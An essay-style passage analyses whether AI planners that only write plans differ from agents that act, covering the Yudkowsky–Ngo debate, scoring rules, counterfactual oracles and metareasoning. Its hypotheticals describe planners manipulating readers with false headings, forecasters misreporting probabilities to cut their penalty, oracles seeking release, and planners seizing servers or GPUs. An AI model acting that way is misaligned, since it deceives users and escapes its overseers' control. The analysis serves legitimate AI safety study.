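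The continuous wrapper also makes this comparison 1,440 times a day. If the planner overrates a pointless plan in one check out of a thousand, the system will do something pointless about 1.4 times a day on average. The request-driven wrapper makes no plans until someone asks for something. To reduce such errors in the continuous wrapper, a designer could require a plan to beat doing nothing by a wide margin, or have the system ask a person before its first step, though the second option would bring back the request.

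A planner can run continuously without acting directly on the world. OASIS took in live radar data and kept working as aircraft arrived, but it gave its directions to human controllers. A navigation app similarly suggests a new route when traffic builds up. The trigger and the channel are separate choices, so more designs are possible than these three wrappers.

### Whether the standing goal is a drive

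If a drive is a state within a system that starts and sustains pursuit of a goal without a new request, the continuous wrapper has one. It needs both the saved goal, which the planner uses to rank plans, and the clock, which calls the planner. Together they start the work when a parcel appears and restart it if the first attempt fails.

The request-driven wrapper sustains the pursuit of an end but doesn't start it. Once someone has asked for a delivery, it keeps going without further prompting, as PLANEX did with its boxes, even when calls go unanswered.

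The continuous system's saved goal can be both a drive and a standing request. If the office manager typed it in and can delete it, the system is following her instruction every time it acts, even if she has forgotten about it. The goal is a standing request because of where it came from and who can withdraw it, and a drive because of what it does inside the system.

The drive and the request can also exist separately. Suppose she tells the system to stop, but her message goes to an inbox that the software never reads. The saved goal keeps producing phone calls after she has withdrawn the request, so it is now only a drive, and the calls are unasked execution. The same is true of a test goal that a developer left in by accident. She could also give a system with no clock a standing instruction to deal with every new parcel. The request would be in force, but the system would do nothing when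 a parcel arrived.

The case is harder if she leaves the firm. She never withdrew the request, so it still seems to be in force, but there may be nobody left who wants the deliveries or knows how to end them.

This is a minimal notion of a drive, and some readers will find it too minimal. A lawn sprinkler on a timer doesn't qualify, because it waters the grass even in the rain, but one with a moisture sensor comes close. A system can have a drive in this sense whether or not it has feelings or wants things the way a person does. The notion is still enough for predicting whether the phone will ring on a morning when nobody has asked for a delivery.

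### Whether the parts can sit in different places

owencb (2024), in *Decomposing Agency*, argues that many of these parts don't have to belong to one system. The username is that of Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the essay with a co-author. They divide agency into four features: goals, the capacity to plan, awareness of the situation, and the means to act. People usually have all four, but can borrow some of them. A client with a goal may go to an adviser for a plan. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes.

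The essay's most unusual example is a public company. Its goal is to maximise shareholder value, and it can take formal actions such as appointing a chief executive. It can't plan, so its board of directors plans for it, using information partly from employees. The essay calls the company a "passive actor" because it acts on the board's decisions.

Shakey is good evidence that the features can be separated, because each came from a different part and no part could have moved a box alone. A user supplied the goal, STRIPS made the plan, a shared model held the information about the rooms, and PLANEX used the vehicle to act.

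The company is weaker evidence because it acts only when people sign documents and make phone calls, and those people have their own reasons for working. The example shows that one party can plan toward another's goal, but not that the arrangement would work if nobody in it were motivated to act.

The four features also leave out what triggers action. A company could have a goal, a board that has settled on the best candidate, accurate information and plenty of money, and still appoint nobody until the board meets and votes, as the company's rules and calendar require. Such rules and calendars fall under what the essay calls "scaffolding", meaning whatever connects the parts and passes information between them. But if scaffolding includes the clock in the continuous wrapper, then whether a planner with a goal, good information and a phone line acts unprompted depends on something outside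 the list of four.

Separating the parts can also make a system work worse. A commenter on *Decomposing Agency* points out that what a system needs to find out depends on its goal. The porter's shift matters for a parcel going to the locked office but not for one going to the loading bay. The commenter expects parts from different sources to work less well together than parts that developed together, and cites bureaucracies as evidence, but doesn't estimate the size of the loss. Nilsson (1973), in *A Hierarchical Robot Planning and Execution System*, deliberately mixed planning and execution, which are usually kept separate, at several levels of a program. The program ran, but it would have needed major additions before it could control a real robot, so it doesn't settle how much the mixing helps.

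Another comment describes a question-answering system connected to a device that acts on its answers to keep something steady, as in content recommendation. With enough optimisation, the combined system could cause strange and harmful distortions without any drive to preserve itself. That seems right, but self-preservation is only one possible drive. The system would still have a target and something that kept it working towards it, much like the continuous parcel system.

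People can work out how to break into their own house without wanting to burgle it, which suggests that planning doesn't have to serve the planner's own ends. The essay's main doubt is whether, in practice, a powerful general planner can be built without accidentally giving it goals that could distort its plans. A planner with such goals could slant the steps it printed for the parcel, even without a phone line. One of the authors wrote a year later that the essay still left many more questions open than it answered.

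## Whether a system that only writes plans differs from one that acts

A system that only writes plans can still affect the world through the people who read them. In a September 2021 online chat, later published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued about how much this matters.

Yudkowsky had in mind a planner that could do much more than deliver parcels. He expected that whoever first built very capable AI would have to do something drastic with it to stop others from building dangerous AI. His stand-in example was designing self-copying microscopic machines that would melt the chips AI runs on. He also asked readers not to describe any one of his replies as his "main argument", because he had tailored them to Ngo's questions.

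### Ngo's hypothetical planner

Ngo described what the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, does as pattern recognition rather than a search for high-scoring results, and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo then imagined a system that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. He asked why it couldn't be as indifferent to results as the visual cortex.

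Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans that people see. He said that if an AI designs microscopic machines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email. Ngo guessed that the objection was about feedback, since developers who train a planner by rating its plans may get one that is good at earning high ratings. Yudkowsky later rephrased this, saying that such a planner would still be choosing plans by their results, the result being that people press "approve".

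He argued that even if developers avoided this problem and got exactly what they had asked for, the system would still write plans that led to high-scoring outcomes when people followed them. He compared asking for a planner that didn't do this to asking for "nonwet water". He thought the work itself was consequentialist, and would remain so even if a time machine with no thoughts produced the plans.

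Ngo tried a more precise version, in which a system takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. Someone then gives it a situation it isn't in, which for the parcel could be an invented building with an invented porter. The system returns a good list of steps, but the porter doesn't exist to be rung. Ngo thought this system differed from one that is trying to achieve goals in its own situation. In a later summary, he wrote that it does consequentialist reasoning "without itself being a consequentialist".

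Yudkowsky granted much of this. He said the description of the system was coherent, and that such a system might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he doubted that ordinary training would produce it. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, yet humans care about more than passing on their genes. Training on invented situations might likewise produce a system that cares about more than those situations. He added that a plan that would kill its operators in an invented situation might also kill them in the real one.

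He worried more that people would imagine a deep psychological difference in which only one of the systems has drives. He said that if the same planner is given the actual world as its hypothetical, it becomes the dangerous system they had feared, without acquiring any new "caring".

Ngo then suggested training the planner to give only the broad outline of a plan. He thought part of any plan would help the person carrying it out and part would work against them. No sharp line separates the two parts, but one might be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky compared this to hoping to keep the good parts of a potion and remove the bad ones.

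Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and the moderator, said he thought listeners would object that the hypothetical planner describes plans that would work, whereas the frightening system carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the frightening system, and so was liable to be frightening in many of the same ways. A shell command is a typed instruction that tells a computer to run something.

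Ngo asked whether training could get a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He meant systems that can do research beyond human ability, not systems of unlimited intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that even 1% would be lethal in a system designing microscopic machines, because to be safe it would have to think about killing its operators so little that it never finished the thought. Ngo summarized Yudkowsky as claiming that no training method could produce the 99/1 split. Yudkowsky clarified that he meant the methods people would come up with first, in the few months or years before someone else built something dangerous.

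The share of time seems a poor measure for either side. If a planner compares a million plans and 10,000 of them manipulate the reader, the outcome depends on whether the planner scores one of those 10,000 highest.

### The reply as an argument

Yudkowsky didn't number his steps, but his reply seems to need these:

1. A planner good enough for a hard task returns plans that would bring about the outcome if someone carried them out.
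2. It works in the same way whether the situation it receives is invented or real.
3. Very little has to be added to get a plan carried out: one command, or a person who follows the steps.
4. So a planner that only writes is nearly as dangerous as a system that acts.

The first premise is close to a definition of a good planner and doesn't establish that working plans are dangerous. A working plan for the parcel is harmless. The conclusion that such plans can be dangerous also depends on a premise that plans for very hard tasks tend to do harm that their readers won't notice.

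The second premise holds for a planner that receives only a situation and a goal. But the real situation, unlike the invented building, includes the planner itself, its screen and its reader. A planner that ranks steps by what would happen if someone took them can ignore the screen. If it instead counts its own output among the causes of the outcome, it could compare wordings by how the reader will react. The real situation supplies facts about readers that some scoring rules would use, but it doesn't change how the planner scores plans.

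The third premise combines a claim about design with a claim about people. The claim about design is true, since the three parcel systems differed by only a few lines of wrapper code. But it doesn't follow that a plan-only system will act, because a developer, an accident or the training process has to supply the missing code. Until then, the planner doesn't ring the front desk. A single edit can also remove that code from a system that acts. The small difference in design is a good reason to worry about what people will do with a planner, but a weak reason to predict that the planner will act by itself.

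Developers have reasons to add the line. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has spent several years on Scientist AI, a design for a system that makes predictions but pursues no goals. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, the biggest practical objection was that people want agents. Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as technically sound in practice.

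The blogger Scott Alexander explained the shell-command remark with an imaginary program called GPT-∞. It is exactly like GPT-3, the 2020 language model, except that it predicts text perfectly. Someone could ask it to continue a paper that solves AI alignment, which sounds safe, or a list of the actions that a malevolent superintelligent AI took in the world's present situation. Because it predicts perfectly, it would get every action right. GPT-∞ must therefore contain an accurate model of such an AI, and that model would only need to be connected to something that acts.

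Alexander conceded that this is less bad than many situations involving very capable AI, because the program isn't trying to add the missing line to itself. He still worried that training, which blindly selects for reward, could add the line by accident if the malevolent version scored better. The example shows that a text predictor can have dangerous knowledge, but not that it tends to use it, because GPT-∞ would continue a story about a harmless librarian just as faithfully.

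People who follow a plan can also take the place of the missing line. If they carry out every step exactly as written, the porter gets the same calls at the same times, and the outcome is the same as it would be with a machine. The outcomes differ only where people refuse a step, change it or get it wrong. Someone reading the parcel plan can cross out "have the office key copied", but only if they notice it and understand what it's for.

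Rohin Shah, another AI researcher in the published conversations, thought this protection was worth something. He argued that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads, so the AI has to be more intelligent before the danger arises. Yudkowsky replied that this is no significant improvement if the plans are meant to be powerful enough to save the world when people carry them out, and that an AI whose plans are too weak for that is about as useful as a rock. Shah seems to be right about the large range of plans that people can check reasonably well. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger for a plan like a list of DNA sequences, which a person may just retype.

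### Three ways to score a written plan

Suppose a planner can print one of three plans for the parcel. Plan A is to get a spare key from the building's owners. It usually works if carried out, but it takes seven phone calls, and most readers give up. Plan B is the familiar plan with the porter and the courier, politely worded. Plan C is to send a courier who may not get past the locked door, and it is printed under the untrue heading "Last chance: book now". The numbers in this example are invented.

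| Plan | Chance of success if carried out | Chance that readers follow it | Chance of success once shown | Readers' approval out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 8 |

A planner that scores plans by their chance of success if carried out picks plan A, as Karnofsky's tool would. A planner that scores them by their chance of approval picks plan B, and one that scores them by the chance of success once the plan is shown picks plan C.

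The chance of success once shown is the product of the two columns before it, assuming that the parcel never arrives if the reader ignores the plan:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{shown}) = P(\text{followed} \mid \text{shown}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{carried out}).$$

Only this rule gives a plan credit for influencing readers as a means to the outcome. C has the worst steps of the three, but it wins because its false heading gets nearly everyone to act. A planner with this rule therefore meets Carlsmith's condition of agentic planning, even without a phone line.

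The rule doesn't always select the pushiest wording. Getting the reader to act matters less if a colleague might deliver the parcel when the reader ignores the plan. B ranks above C once the chance of the colleague doing so exceeds about 8%, and A ranks above both once it exceeds 42%.

Scoring plans by readers' approval selects for plans that please readers, whether or not the parcel arrives. A planner might manipulate readers by leaving out an awkward step to earn a higher rating, but it has no incentive to influence what they do after rating the plan. For long-term questions, developers may have little choice but to score approval. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a plan for a healthy climate in 100 years. Nobody can wait that long to see whether the plan worked before rewarding the system. They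 describe a proposal to have two systems debate the best course of action and reward the one that convinces the user. The opponent can expose flaws in a bad plan, but nothing guarantees that the winner is right.

The "success if carried out" rule looks like the safest of the three, but it is hard to train a system on it because people see results only for the plans they follow. Suppose a system reports a chance of success for each plan, the user always follows the plan with the highest reported chance, and developers penalise the system by the squared error of its forecast for that plan. If Plan A has a 90% chance of success and the system reports this honestly, its expected penalty is 0.09. A hopeless plan with a 2% chance has an expected penalty of about 0.02, because its failure is easy to predict. The system therefore gets a lower expected penalty by reporting 2% for the hopeless plan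 and 1% for Plan A. The user then follows the hopeless plan, and because nobody tries Plan A, nobody discovers that the system misreported its chance of success.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a 2010 proof that such forecasts cannot be used to choose the best action, and two ways around it. The user can choose at random, giving every plan some chance of being picked, but will then sometimes follow plans that look terrible. Or the system can choose the action itself and earn a reward proportional to how well things turn out. This leads to the best action, but makes the reward depend on what happens in the world. If the user can still ignore the system's choice, the system has an incentive to be persuasive.

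### Answers that nobody is supposed to read

A related problem is that predictions can cause the outcomes they describe. Everitt and colleagues describe a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. Investors believe it, the company goes bankrupt as a result, and the system receives a perfect accuracy score.

A prediction that still holds after people hear it is called a fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that a system scored for accuracy will generally not report a fixed point when its prediction affects the result. In their simulations, the reported figure was often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. For questions with two possible outcomes, they found scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring report arbitrarily close to a fixed point, if the prediction's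 influence is limited. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

Stuart Armstrong proposes rewarding the system only when nobody reads its answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this design a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would get its readers to release it, and being released earns the maximum reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer would remove its incentive to seek release, but also its incentive to give a useful answer.

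Their solution is an erasure event, $E$, which happens at random with a small probability. If it happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits to learn the true value, $F$, and scores the oracle's answer, $o$. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. With a squared-error score, the reward is

$$R = I_E \times \left(-(F-o)^2\right),$$

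where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. The best answer is the average value of $F$ in cases of erasure, $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$. Nobody reads the answer in those cases, so its wording can't change $F$. An answer that tricks its readers into opening the box earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward whenever it has readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to answer 6, and publishing that answer raised the profit to 7.8. The only published prediction that would have been correct was 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error therefore fell to zero for erased answers but not for published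 ones. The design gives up accuracy when people read the answer so that the oracle gains nothing by influencing them.

Sometimes people want an answer that describes what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a warning about a future risk should prove false, because people should read it and prevent the harm. It also describes a version in which answers are erased only inside the oracle's planning model, so no real answers are wasted. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the idea also works for a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence and has no reward function.

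Applying this to plans is awkward. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is erased. The problem is worse for a planner that invents its own steps, because someone would have to carry out a plan that nobody has read. A machine could carry it out, but then the plan-only system would need an execution loop.

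Their other design avoids this by limiting the answers the oracle can give. A low-bandwidth oracle picks from a list that people have already judged safe. For example, it could choose one of five research projects and earn a reward based on how much better that project does than another chosen at random. People do read these answers, so choosing a project could still help it succeed, but the oracle can't add a persuasive heading or an extra step. Combining several such oracles weakens the protection. Even if 5-bit messages are safe, two oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit answer could together produce something dangerous.

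Counterfactual oracles can also interfere with one another. If people respond to an erased answer by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. Two organisations that run oracles without coordinating their erasures could have the same problem. In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a discussion thread, one participant asks how to secure the automatic scorer and the container against a superintelligence. Another says it is unclear what abilities the proposal assumes the oracle has. The mathematics shows only that a manipulative answer would gain the oracle nothing if both the scorer and the container worked.

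*The Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, develops the same idea further. It treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the ways a system can affect the world. The design limits goal-directedness and affordances but not intelligence. Its training is "consequence-invariant", which means that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing the change doesn't improve its training score (*AI Safety*, 2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) extends this to subtler feedback. Developers must not choose between saved versions of the predictor by how accurate they were in use, since that could favour a version that makes its own predictions come true.

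This still leaves questions with several self-fulfilling answers. If a system predicts that the parcel will be late, the courier may not hurry, and if it predicts that the parcel will be on time, the porter may wait by the door. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has separate software choose between such answers by explicit criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a system that answers with a set of values, so that it has no choice to make. This approach leaves the answer's influence on people in place, since they consult an oracle to be influenced by it.

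Both solutions concern what a finished predictor would do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also raises the question of whether training might produce dangerous versions while the predictor is still making errors.

### Whether the search is the danger

A planner could ignore its readers and still write a plan that harms them when they follow it. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised conversation between the LessWrong member Raemon and the researcher John Wentworth, presents this as the difficulty. Wentworth asks Raemon to picture a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, with none yet chosen or carried out. He thinks most of the plans near the top would involve gaining resources and power, because these help with almost anything. Most ways of gaining power would also be bad for people,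 because human values are complicated and a plan has to get a lot right to respect them.

Raemon suggests that a careful researcher could read the plans and reject the unfriendly ones. Wentworth replies that good plans are far rarer than people think when they imagine asking for 100 and finding half of them reasonable. A researcher would have to read an enormous number of plans, and might not recognise a bad one.

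A commenter, evidently Ngo, replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument's wording fits all of them equally well, yet chess programs win without seizing power. He guessed that the argument also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and asked what makes curing cancer dangerous when those tasks are not.

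Others replied that chess is safe because the program can only output legal moves. An AI that could suggest anything might advise the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, hinting at an affair, so that the grandmaster loses on purpose. This seems a good answer, but it implies that the danger comes partly from the range of permitted outputs, and not only from the search. One commenter made a similar point about treating cancer. If a planner can output only a chemical mixture for injection, a mixture that seizes power would need to contain something like tiny robots, so such mixtures are a small part of what it searches. If it outputs a computer program to run on a server, the program needs considerable power just to reach a patient.

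Another commenter imagined testing every arrangement of 100 atoms to find the smallest working logic gate. The search would be enormous, but it would model only atoms in a vacuum, so nothing would bias it toward an answer that affects people.

The commenters also disagreed about how much the rarity of good plans matters. Picking out a plan that is one in a hundred takes about 7 bits of information, or roughly seven yes-or-no questions that each halve the field. Picking out one in ten billion takes about 33 bits. One commenter thought that developers could find the rarer plans by training a model to imitate human judgments and then using it to guide the search. A critic objected that a person who spends ten hours on each plan would need about 100,000 years to get through a hundred million of them. The first commenter answered that people don't have to wait for a perfect plan, because they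 can judge which of two bad ones is better. Researchers used such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The critic agreed that this works for some problems but said it doesn't work for others, such as reversing the scrambling functions that protect passwords.

Mistakes by the judge may be a bigger problem than rarity. Suppose a judge passes every good plan and one harmful plan in a million. With 100 harmful plans for every good one, 10,000 good plans pass for each harmful one. With $10^{50}$ harmful plans for every good one, $10^{44}$ harmful plans pass for each good one. Extra checks help, but less than they would if their mistakes were independent, because a plan that fools one reader may well fool the next. Nobody in the discussion knew the real ratio, which depends on the task and on what the planner can output.

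Soares added that the world is often too unpredictable for a complete plan. He wrote that if the task is hard enough, an oracle can fail to find a plan, run out of time or memory, return a plan that involves running another reasoning system, or require a stream of observations and give one action at a time. He allowed that curing cancer might not be hard enough for this, since a lot of fast trial and error might be enough to find a cure.

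Other commenters tested his point with chess, asking whether a superintelligence could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. One of them looked for an opening in which Carlsen's replies were easy to predict. The best line he found lasted six moves, with about a 20% chance that Carlsen would make all six expected replies. Even if each reply were 98% certain, Carlsen would make every expected reply in a 40-move game only 45% of the time. The book would need pages for every other likely reply, and the beginner would have to remember them.

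An oracle that sees the board after each move doesn't have this problem. It needs to print only the next move. The beginner plays it and reports the new position, so together they form an execution loop. The beginner can still refuse a move but has little basis for doing so, because the move's value depends on later moves that the oracle hasn't printed.

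## Planning as a series of actions inside the planner

A planner that only prints its answer still has to decide how to search for it. A twenty-step errand has too many possible sequences to check one by one, so the planner must choose which ones to consider, which records to read and when to abandon a line of thought. On one view, making these choices is already a kind of acting, and a planner that is good at it will probably act in the outside world too.

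A commenter on the 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and Ngo considered an AI that has to produce a "nanobot plan", meaning a design for something like Yudkowsky's chip-melting machines. The commenter argued that if the plan needs new insights, the only way to get it is to build something like an agent that is trying to create it. This system could reread a journal article or think through a possibility. It would make plans for finding the plan and carry them out. It might learn more about the chemistry of boron, and it would plausibly need some ability to improve its own thinking.

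The commenter called all of these steps internal and thought an AI that kept to them would be safe while it ran. But seizing more computers would also help with boron, and the commenter knew of no way to build a powerful AI that would definitely read the article and leave the computers alone. The AI could seize them before it printed anything, so checking the finished plan wouldn't prevent this.

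The argument makes four claims:

1. A planner can't find plans for hard tasks by checking every possibility.
2. It therefore has to choose what to compute, and it does this well only if it chooses computations for their expected results.
3. Nobody requests each of these choices.
4. A system that chooses its internal steps this way will also take external steps when they would help and it has the means.

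The third claim matters less than it seems to. Someone who asks for a plan presumably accepts whatever thinking it takes, just as someone who says "Get it there by noon" accepts phone calls they didn't list. Reading about boron is therefore part of the request. Seizing the computers would be execution that nobody asked for, but the argument reaches that step only if the fourth claim is true.

### What more thinking is worth

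Metareasoning is the choice of what to compute. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when I. J. Good proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it from the late 1980s, distinguishing the choice of an action in the real world from the choice of which computations to run beforehand.

Let $\mu_i$ be the score that the planner expects from option $i$, given what it has computed so far, and let $\mu_i'$ be the score it will expect after one more computation. If that computation costs $c$, its value is

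$$\text{VOC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i'\right] - \max_i \mu_i - c.$$

This is the expected value of the best option afterwards, minus the value of the present best, minus the cost.

Suppose the best parcel plan so far has a 60% chance of success, so its score is 0.60. The planner could go through the staff list for someone else with a key. There is a 30% chance that this turns up a plan worth 0.90, and otherwise it finds nothing better. The delay costs 0.05. The value of searching the list is

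$$(0.3 \times 0.90 + 0.7 \times 0.60) - 0.60 - 0.05 = 0.04,$$

so the planner should think on. If the chance of finding the better plan were below one in six, it should stop and print what it has. Once it has found a plan worth 0.90, another search can add at most 0.10, so it's worth 0.05 only if the planner has at least an even chance of finding a perfect plan.

A computation that can't change which plan comes out on top is worth nothing, however much it reveals.

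The formula assumes that the planner will stop after one more computation. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a planner following this one-step rule continues, an ideal planner would too, but the rule often makes the planner stop too early. Suppose the only plan that could beat the current one is to ask the cleaner, which is sure to work if she has a key and is in the building. Each condition is 60% likely. Finding out that she has a key raises the value of asking her only to 0.60, which is no better than the current plan, so one lookup appears to lose 0.05. But there is a 36% chance that both conditions hold. If the planner makes the second lookup only when the first succeeds, the pair gains about 0.06 on average, after subtracting 0.05 for each lookup made.

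The first lookup is useful only because of the second, just as ringing the front desk earns no points by itself. The boron detour would have the same structure. To think efficiently about a hard problem, a planner needs plans for its thinking as well as a rule for choosing the next thought.

Hay and colleagues also show that the average number of computations an ideal planner performs can't exceed the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of each computation. For the parcel, that average is at most 0.40 divided by 0.05, or eight. Individual runs can be much longer, because the evidence may keep balancing out.

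Choosing the best series of computations is itself a planning problem, and it can be harder than the original one. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that doing it optimally would need another reasoner to manage the first, and so on. Programs avoid this regress with a shortcut such as the one-step rule. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats reasoning as a decision problem in which the states are beliefs and the actions are computations, so that a program can learn which computations to run. Either way, some part of the planner runs without anything first weighing up its results, so planning can't consist entirely of chosen actions.

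### Programs that never leave the board

*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), which dates from about 1990, describes a program that applies this theory to the board game Othello. The program treats looking at one more position as an action with a benefit and a downside. It keeps taking the action with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then makes its move. It can ignore a position if no change in that position's value could affect which move is best.

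Russell tested his program against a standard one that searched six moves deep. He set the penalty for time so that his program would play at least as well, and it won six games to two. Eight games are weak evidence of playing strength, but his program examined only about 76,000 positions, compared with its opponent's 4.6 million.

The first three claims of the argument are true of the program. It can't search everything, it chooses each computation for its expected benefit, and nobody requests those choices one by one. Its only outside action is playing Othello. Chess engines also direct their own search without acting outside the game, and Karnofsky's list of tools, which Gwern quotes, includes the chess engine Rybka.

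People wrote the rules that control search in Russell's program, but a trained network can learn to look ahead without such rules. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two earlier findings. Researchers found representations of the best moves up to three turns ahead in the chess network Leela Chess Zero, and the sequence of box moves needed to solve a puzzle in a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. These networks also plan only within the game, although each study covers only one game.

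Board-game programs therefore refute the claim that any system that directs its own search will also act outside that search. They are weaker evidence about a system that can do research, because a game program can only output legal moves and its model of the world contains only the board. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this isolation with Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He chooses what to do in the game, but doesn't try to improve the brain he is thinking with. Russell's program manages its own search, but represents it only as a penalty for each position. Nothing on its board or in its list of computations represents a computer that it could take over.

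Adding one item to the list would change this. Suppose taking over an idle server next door would raise the parcel planner's chance of finding the 0.90 plan from 30% to 50%, but subtract another 0.01 from the value of thinking. That value would then be 0.09 with the server, compared with 0.04 without it. A planner following the rule would take over the server, because the formula has no term for who owns it. The same rule can't lead the planner to take over the server if that option isn't on the list.

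A designer who writes the list by hand can leave out taking over the server, or penalize it so heavily that the rule never chooses it. This is much harder for a language model with access to a command line, since almost anything someone could type is on its list.

### Where the inside ends

Gwern thinks there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers that the algorithm can control to different degrees. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and which outside databases to search. Gwern argues that the same learning algorithms can make all of these choices, and that a system performs better the more of them it controls.

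One of his examples has the same structure as Russell and Wefald's formula. If a network can control how long it computes and its training rewards only accuracy, it will compute for as long as it can on every problem. Designers therefore penalize each extra pass. Without the penalty $c$, more computation would never appear worse than stopping.

The parcel planner could find out who is on duty by reading a rota in its own memory, fetching the rota from the office server, or ringing the front desk. All three might supply the same fact and score the same in the formula, because the formula doesn't distinguish between what happens inside the planner and what happens outside it. But the server has to answer a request, and the call interrupts someone. The formula was also in use before it was applied to thinking. Hay and colleagues note that in the classical version of the problem, the evidence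 might come from physical samples of a batch of products.

Hay and colleagues also give a reason to keep simulations separate from real actions. Simulating a bad action usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one, but trying it for real can do far more harm. A popular method for choosing simulations in Go borrowed a rule meant for real trials, which made it too reluctant to explore moves that looked poor. Hay and colleagues' own rules did better. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a planner that used a rule for simulations to choose real actions might break down the office door to see what happened. The same rule can't choose both simulations and real actions well unless someone changes the penalties it uses.

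Gwern's examples mostly show that one training method works at many levels. The fourth claim requires a single trained system to carry a habit from one level to another. A network that has learned to adjust another network's training does so by outputting a few numbers. The same method could train a different network to move a robot arm, but that wouldn't give the first network any way to move the arm.

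He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) on software that manages its own search. The software might start by planning which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. It could then find a plan that begins with getting more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it. Bostrom writes that a catastrophe may follow when the software carries out this plan.

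The passage explains how the software might find the plan, but it explains less well why the software would carry it out. Bostrom's worry applies to a system designed so that the same loop can carry out both "explore boron first" and "get more computers". Designers build such a system when they give a language model a command line and let it decide what to run.

### Whether research skill carries over

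A system like that might extend its habit of getting what it needs for its thinking to things it shouldn't take. In *context dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue on an AI safety forum, Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning project. They ask whether it would also get extra graphics processors by finding some on a server, then hunting for passwords, deceiving staff or exploiting a flaw in software it is allowed to run.

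mattmacdermott thinks it might not. An AI that learns from human work could become very good at recombining human research tactics, and if taking over processors isn't one of them, it may never consider doing so. He treats how much a system knows as separate from how much of that knowledge it uses to plan. It could understand exactly how to break into a server without ever treating a break-in as an option. It could also choose chess moves by looking ahead and jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

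Gillen replies that research constantly involves noticing that you lack some knowledge, getting it, and using it to plan further. An AI that has done this in thousands of settings has probably learned the pattern in a general form. He also claims that in any genuinely new project he could find more than ten parts that are less like the training data than getting the processors is. It would be odd for an AI that can manage those parts to fail at getting processors. He accepts that an AI could have a stable rule against taking processors, but expects the rule to be about as hard to instil as the right goal.

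mattmacdermott had no refutation, though he said he would rather discuss the AI's propensity to take the processors than its capability. Gillen agreed that propensity was what he had meant. His argument seems much stronger for capability. A human researcher who runs short of processors usually waits in a queue, asks for a bigger budget or runs a smaller experiment, and an AI that learned the general pattern from human work would learn those responses with it. Developers can also penalise theft when they catch it, although mattmacdermott expects them to miss some cases.

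They also had no good way to measure how far a task is from the training data. Gillen relied on intuition, and said a proper measure would have to reflect the kinds of generalisation the training method favours.

### Looking for plans inside language models

Researchers have begun to look for planning inside language models. *ParaScopes* (2025) says that some of the strongest evidence comes from tracing a model's internal circuits, and cites a study that used this method to find planning when a model writes poems. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied models on artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text. How far ahead the models planned depended on the task. The models also kept information about correct continuations they didn't use, which is some evidence that they consider alternatives.

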